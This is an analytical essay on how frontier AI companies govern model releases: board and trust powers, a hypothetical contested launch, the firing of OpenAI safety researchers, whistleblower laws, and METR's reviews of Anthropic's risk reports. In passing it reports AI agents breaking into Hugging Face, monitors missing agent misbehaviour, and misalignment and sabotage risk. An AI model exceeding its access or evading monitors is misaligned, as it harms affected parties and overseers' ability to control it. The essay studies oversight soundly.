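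The trust's main power is to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's share structure, its trustees may not directly own company stock. The trustees could choose directors who would replace the chief executive, without the support of people who profit from a launch. The trust has already appointed directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

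On almost everything else, the seven founders can together outvote all other shareholders. Fortune reported that they hold, through a holding company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote. Each has pledged to give away most of their wealth, which reduces their financial stake in any one product but not their control, and a leader can also fear losing control. Their vote ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

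Founder control can also protect caution. Investors who wanted Anthropic to release a model sooner would find it difficult to force the founders' hand.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each, as Meta warns investors in its annual reports. Shareholders elect the directors, so if the board dismissed him, he could soon replace its members and get his job back. A safety officer who disagreed with him about chatbots in 2024 could have gone to the board, but the directors could have done little more than try to persuade him. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, do not choose most of their company's directors.

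Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Google's chief executive, who can overrule him. Under the February 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after an internal governance body had found the safety case adequate. On paper, this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the review group only advises. But the governance bodies consist of company insiders. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has led one of them, the AGI Safety Council.

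### One warning at two companies

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each plan to release a model in two weeks, and their chief executives have announced the launch dates. Automated tests suggest that neither model can help experts develop a new biological weapon, but a tester at each company thinks the tests understate the model's ability.

At OpenAI, a committed leader could prevail at five points:

1. **Coverage.** If the model is an update, the leader can argue that the existing report on safeguards still applies. The advisory group decides unclear cases.
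2. **Evidence.** Because the scores are below the preset level, the group may recommend no further action. The tester needs it to order a "deep dive", such as trials with outside experts, which could easily take longer than two weeks.
3. **Advice.** The leader appoints the group's members and its chair, who settles disagreements.
4. **Decision.** The leader can reject the group's advice or go ahead without it.
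5. **Oversight.** The leader may describe the dispute to directors as a technical detail, or not mention it.

Anthropic's procedure has different weak points:

1. **Timing.** Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with every model. A model released in between needs its own published risk analysis only if Anthropic finds it significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A leader could maintain that it isn't.
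2. **Decision.** No test score obliges the two executives to stop. They weigh risks against benefits, and a leader who believes in the product will tend to see large benefits.
3. **Competitors.** The leader can avoid needing the trust's approval by arguing that the risk is low in itself. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so would probably judge how much the argument about rivals mattered.
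4. **Outside review.** Reviewers receive a report up to a week after the board does, and have 30 days to comment. Their criticism could arrive 37 days after the directors saw the report, when the model might already be in use. Anthropic says it is working towards finishing outside reviews earlier.

The tester at Anthropic has one clear advantage over a tester at OpenAI if the model goes into a Risk Report. Colleagues' criticisms of the report go to the executives with it, and afterwards to the board and the trust, so directors would see the objection without having to ask for it. OpenAI's directors might first have to learn that an objection existed. Neither procedure guarantees that directors will hear the warning before the launch.

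### How the structures compare with the tested remedies

Handing the decision to someone new is the remedy for escalation of commitment with the broadest experimental support, but both companies normally leave release decisions to the chief executive. Their boards can step in, but they would have to overrule someone they chose, often at short notice. Anthropic comes closer to this remedy when its case for a release depends on competitors, because people outside management must then agree.

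Adding reviewers helps less if they all think alike. Suppose that each of three reviewers would object to half of all dangerous releases. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875.$$

If reviewers share the same hopes and read the same summary, they will tend to object together or not at all, and the chance of an objection falls towards 50%. It therefore matters that OpenAI's leadership appoints the whole advisory group, and that Anthropic's two signatories can both be founders.

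Anthropic's regular reports fit the evidence on monitoring fairly well, because they are due whether or not a product team admits to a problem. OpenAI has also promised its committee regular reports but has not published a timetable.

Neither company has a release rule that an outsider wrote and only an outsider can change. The laws behind OpenAI's second framework come closest, though they let OpenAI set many of its own limits. Both companies also require written reasons for their decisions, a form of process accountability that has weak experimental support.

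Most of the powers that could stop a committed leader have no public record of use:

| Who holds the power | Power | Publicly reported use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Delay a release | None |
| OpenAI's board | Reverse a release decision | None |
| OpenAI's board | Dismiss the chief executive | November 2023, undone within days |
| Anthropic's trust | Elect directors | Yes |
| Anthropic's trust | Request an outside review | None |
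| Anthropic's board and trust | Refuse a report that relies on competitors' risks | None |
| Google DeepMind's review bodies | Reject a safety case | None |

Some of these powers are only months old, and companies may keep their use confidential. Companies could, without revealing anything sensitive, publish each year how many releases a committee reviewed, how many it delayed or changed, and how often the chief executive went against its advice.

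## Protection for staff who object and access for outside evaluators

Directors can delay or reverse a release only if somebody tells them it may be dangerous. If the leader who wants the release also controls what the board hears, staff have to raise the concern another way. They can use a confidential internal channel, write directly to the board, or take the warning to a regulator, an outside evaluator or the public.

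### What each route costs the messenger

A confidential internal channel is the least risky way for staff to object, because they break no agreement and can stay anonymous. But the content of a warning can identify its author. If only four people saw a test result, a manager who reads an anonymous complaint about it knows that one of those four probably wrote it. The complaint may also reach someone who works for the leader.

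An employee who writes to the board bypasses the people who set their pay, and directors may then ask those people for their side. Keeping the employee's name secret can weaken the board's case, as it may have done when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but it may be slow, and it can act only on warnings that fall within its powers. OceanGate sued David Lochridge even though he had gone to a regulator. Someone with a strong legal claim may still spend years without a salary before winning it.

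Outside evaluators often understand a technical warning better than a regulator, but they can't stop a release. Staff usually need their employer's permission to share information with evaluators, and may not know exactly what that permission covers.

Going public can put the most pressure on a company, but a staff member who does it can't take it back. They could be sued, lose their shares and find it harder to get hired elsewhere. If they respect a confidentiality agreement, they may have to omit the details that would persuade people. Former colleagues will probably also see them as an opponent, and in the experiments with auditors, participants listened less to opponents.

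### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff in the same week that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

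The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. A week later, the three researchers published a four-page letter addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. They denied leaking concerns to The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to ensure that its models can still be closely monitored and to honour its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending or narrowing METR's work.

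Each gave a different account of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she asked it to when she no longer needed the access. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

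OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It denied retaliation, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

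OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the three broke, what information they mishandled, who received it, or whether all three did the same thing. Employers often have legal and privacy reasons to say little about a dismissal. But OpenAI publicly accused these employees of a breach of trust, and they can't easily rebut an accusation that lacks details.

Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be true, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it more than the employer allows. His messages to METR would help settle the matter. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, since IT requests usually leave a record and an email system may log who opened what. Balesni's claim is the hardest to check because it concerns motive.

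The dismissals alone are not evidence of escalation. Nobody has shown that a leader fired the three employees to protect a particular release, and OpenAI had just given up a release because of evidence from its safety staff. The employees had feared that OpenAI might end METR's work, but on 16 November it signed new agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. An employee who can't tell which action led to Korbak losing his job may avoid everything that resembles it, including conversations that OpenAI wants its staff to have with evaluators. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing the rules for such conversations, without discussing the three cases.

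### The exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's leadership, left without signing.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and had no intention of doing so. VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) reports that the company then promised to remove the ban on criticism and the equity provisions, and admitted that they had been inappropriate. The terms could still have done harm, because someone whose savings are mostly in company shares may keep quiet because of a threat that the company never carries out.

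In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat describes as protections for whistleblowers and critics:

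1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding earned money.
2. Staff could anonymously take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Companies would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

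Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the letter's signatories called the company reckless but offered few details. The objection is fair, and it limits the letter's value as evidence, because outsiders can't examine any particular warning. But the signatories' complaint was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving such details.

That August, Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener about his AI safety bill, SB 1047. They said OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", Fortune (2024) reported. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but in 2025 he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections.

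### Three whistleblower laws

The table compares SB 53 with European law and a bill in the US Congress. The European protection comes from a 2019 directive on whistleblowers, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees, and contractors |
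| Concerns that qualify | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failure to respond to a serious public danger, or weak security against theft |
| Where to report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |
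| Remedy | Court orders against the developer, and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Proposed in May 2025 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their warning probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

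The law also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to each person who files a report and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. This could give directors a second source of information about a disputed launch, though a quarterly report may arrive well after the launch.

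SB 53 does not cover many of the warnings in this field. Meta's child safety staff objected to sexualized chatbots, which would hardly count as a catastrophic risk under the law. It also does not protect contractors, or engineers whose jobs don't involve safety incidents, although they may be the first to notice a fault. California's older whistleblower law covers employees more generally, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer is breaking a law or regulation.

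The European rules protect many more people, and the EU's AI Office has a confidential online tool for reports about general-purpose models. A worker can go public if the authorities fail to act within a set period, usually three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. But a researcher employed in San Francisco might struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer.

The American bill would protect people who report serious danger even if the company had broken no law, which matters because few federal laws deal specifically with AI safety. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by the end of the current session on 3 January 2027. Congress could also weaken state protections. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief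 executive, replied that the company had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

None of the three laws lists private evaluators among the people staff can safely report to. Korbak would probably count as a covered employee under SB 53, but a conversation with METR would not by itself be a protected disclosure. SB 53 would have protected him if he had taken the same information to California's attorney general and reasonably believed it revealed a catastrophic danger. The second principle in the 2024 letter would have closed this gap.

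### What METR saw at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can also look for problems itself, so that no employee has to report them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's August report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

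Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A more capable model would remove their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, so their agreement may not last long.

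The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say the company's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. The unused veto could still have influenced how they wrote, though there is no sign that it did.

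METR has also caught factual errors. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced closer access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove sensitive information.

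METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. It used this closer access to study the risk that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

This is close to a comparison that most of the cases lack, in which someone without the leader's stake judges much of the same evidence. METR's staff had no product to launch, and they read an ambiguous result less favourably than Anthropic did. But one disagreement does not show bias, because careful people can differ about a threshold. METR also does not decide on releases, so nobody knows whether it would have acted differently with Anthropic's responsibilities.

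Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. These conditions are useful, but they don't cover friendships or an evaluator's fear of losing access after a harsh report. A regulator could reduce that fear by requiring companies to admit evaluators they did not choose.

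### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because malicious actors could use it and because some of it is commercially sensitive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company explains that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Keeping such information secret is partly about profit, but people who worry about a race between AI companies also have good reason to want it kept secret.

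METR has often accepted developers' reasons for secrecy. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged that the company's redactions were justified on balance. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read five passages that the public could not see and assessed the decisions to withhold them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redactions mattered to METR's conclusions except those noted in the report.

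In the November assessment, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and describe the missing evidence in general terms. But it reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where other experts might disagree.

Redactions can mislead even when each one is reasonable. Suppose a company's monitor caught 15 cases of misbehaviour by AI agents and missed five. A detailed account of a miss could teach an attacker how to avoid the monitor, so the company withholds all five. The public then sees 15 catches out of 15, although the monitor caught only 75%. The company could correct this by publishing the number of misses without the details.

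In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on private judgement at all while the science is so young. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled standards, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. She argues they can't develop one if the evidence stays hidden. This is a strong argument for publishing test methods and results, but a weaker one for publishing training secrets, which could help a rival build a more dangerous model sooner.

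*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, one of four outside evaluators. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

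Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The rule about conversations has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken and an evaluator should not publish rumours. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. But asking for confirmation could reveal that somebody had talked, and if few people knew the fact, OpenAI might be able to guess who.
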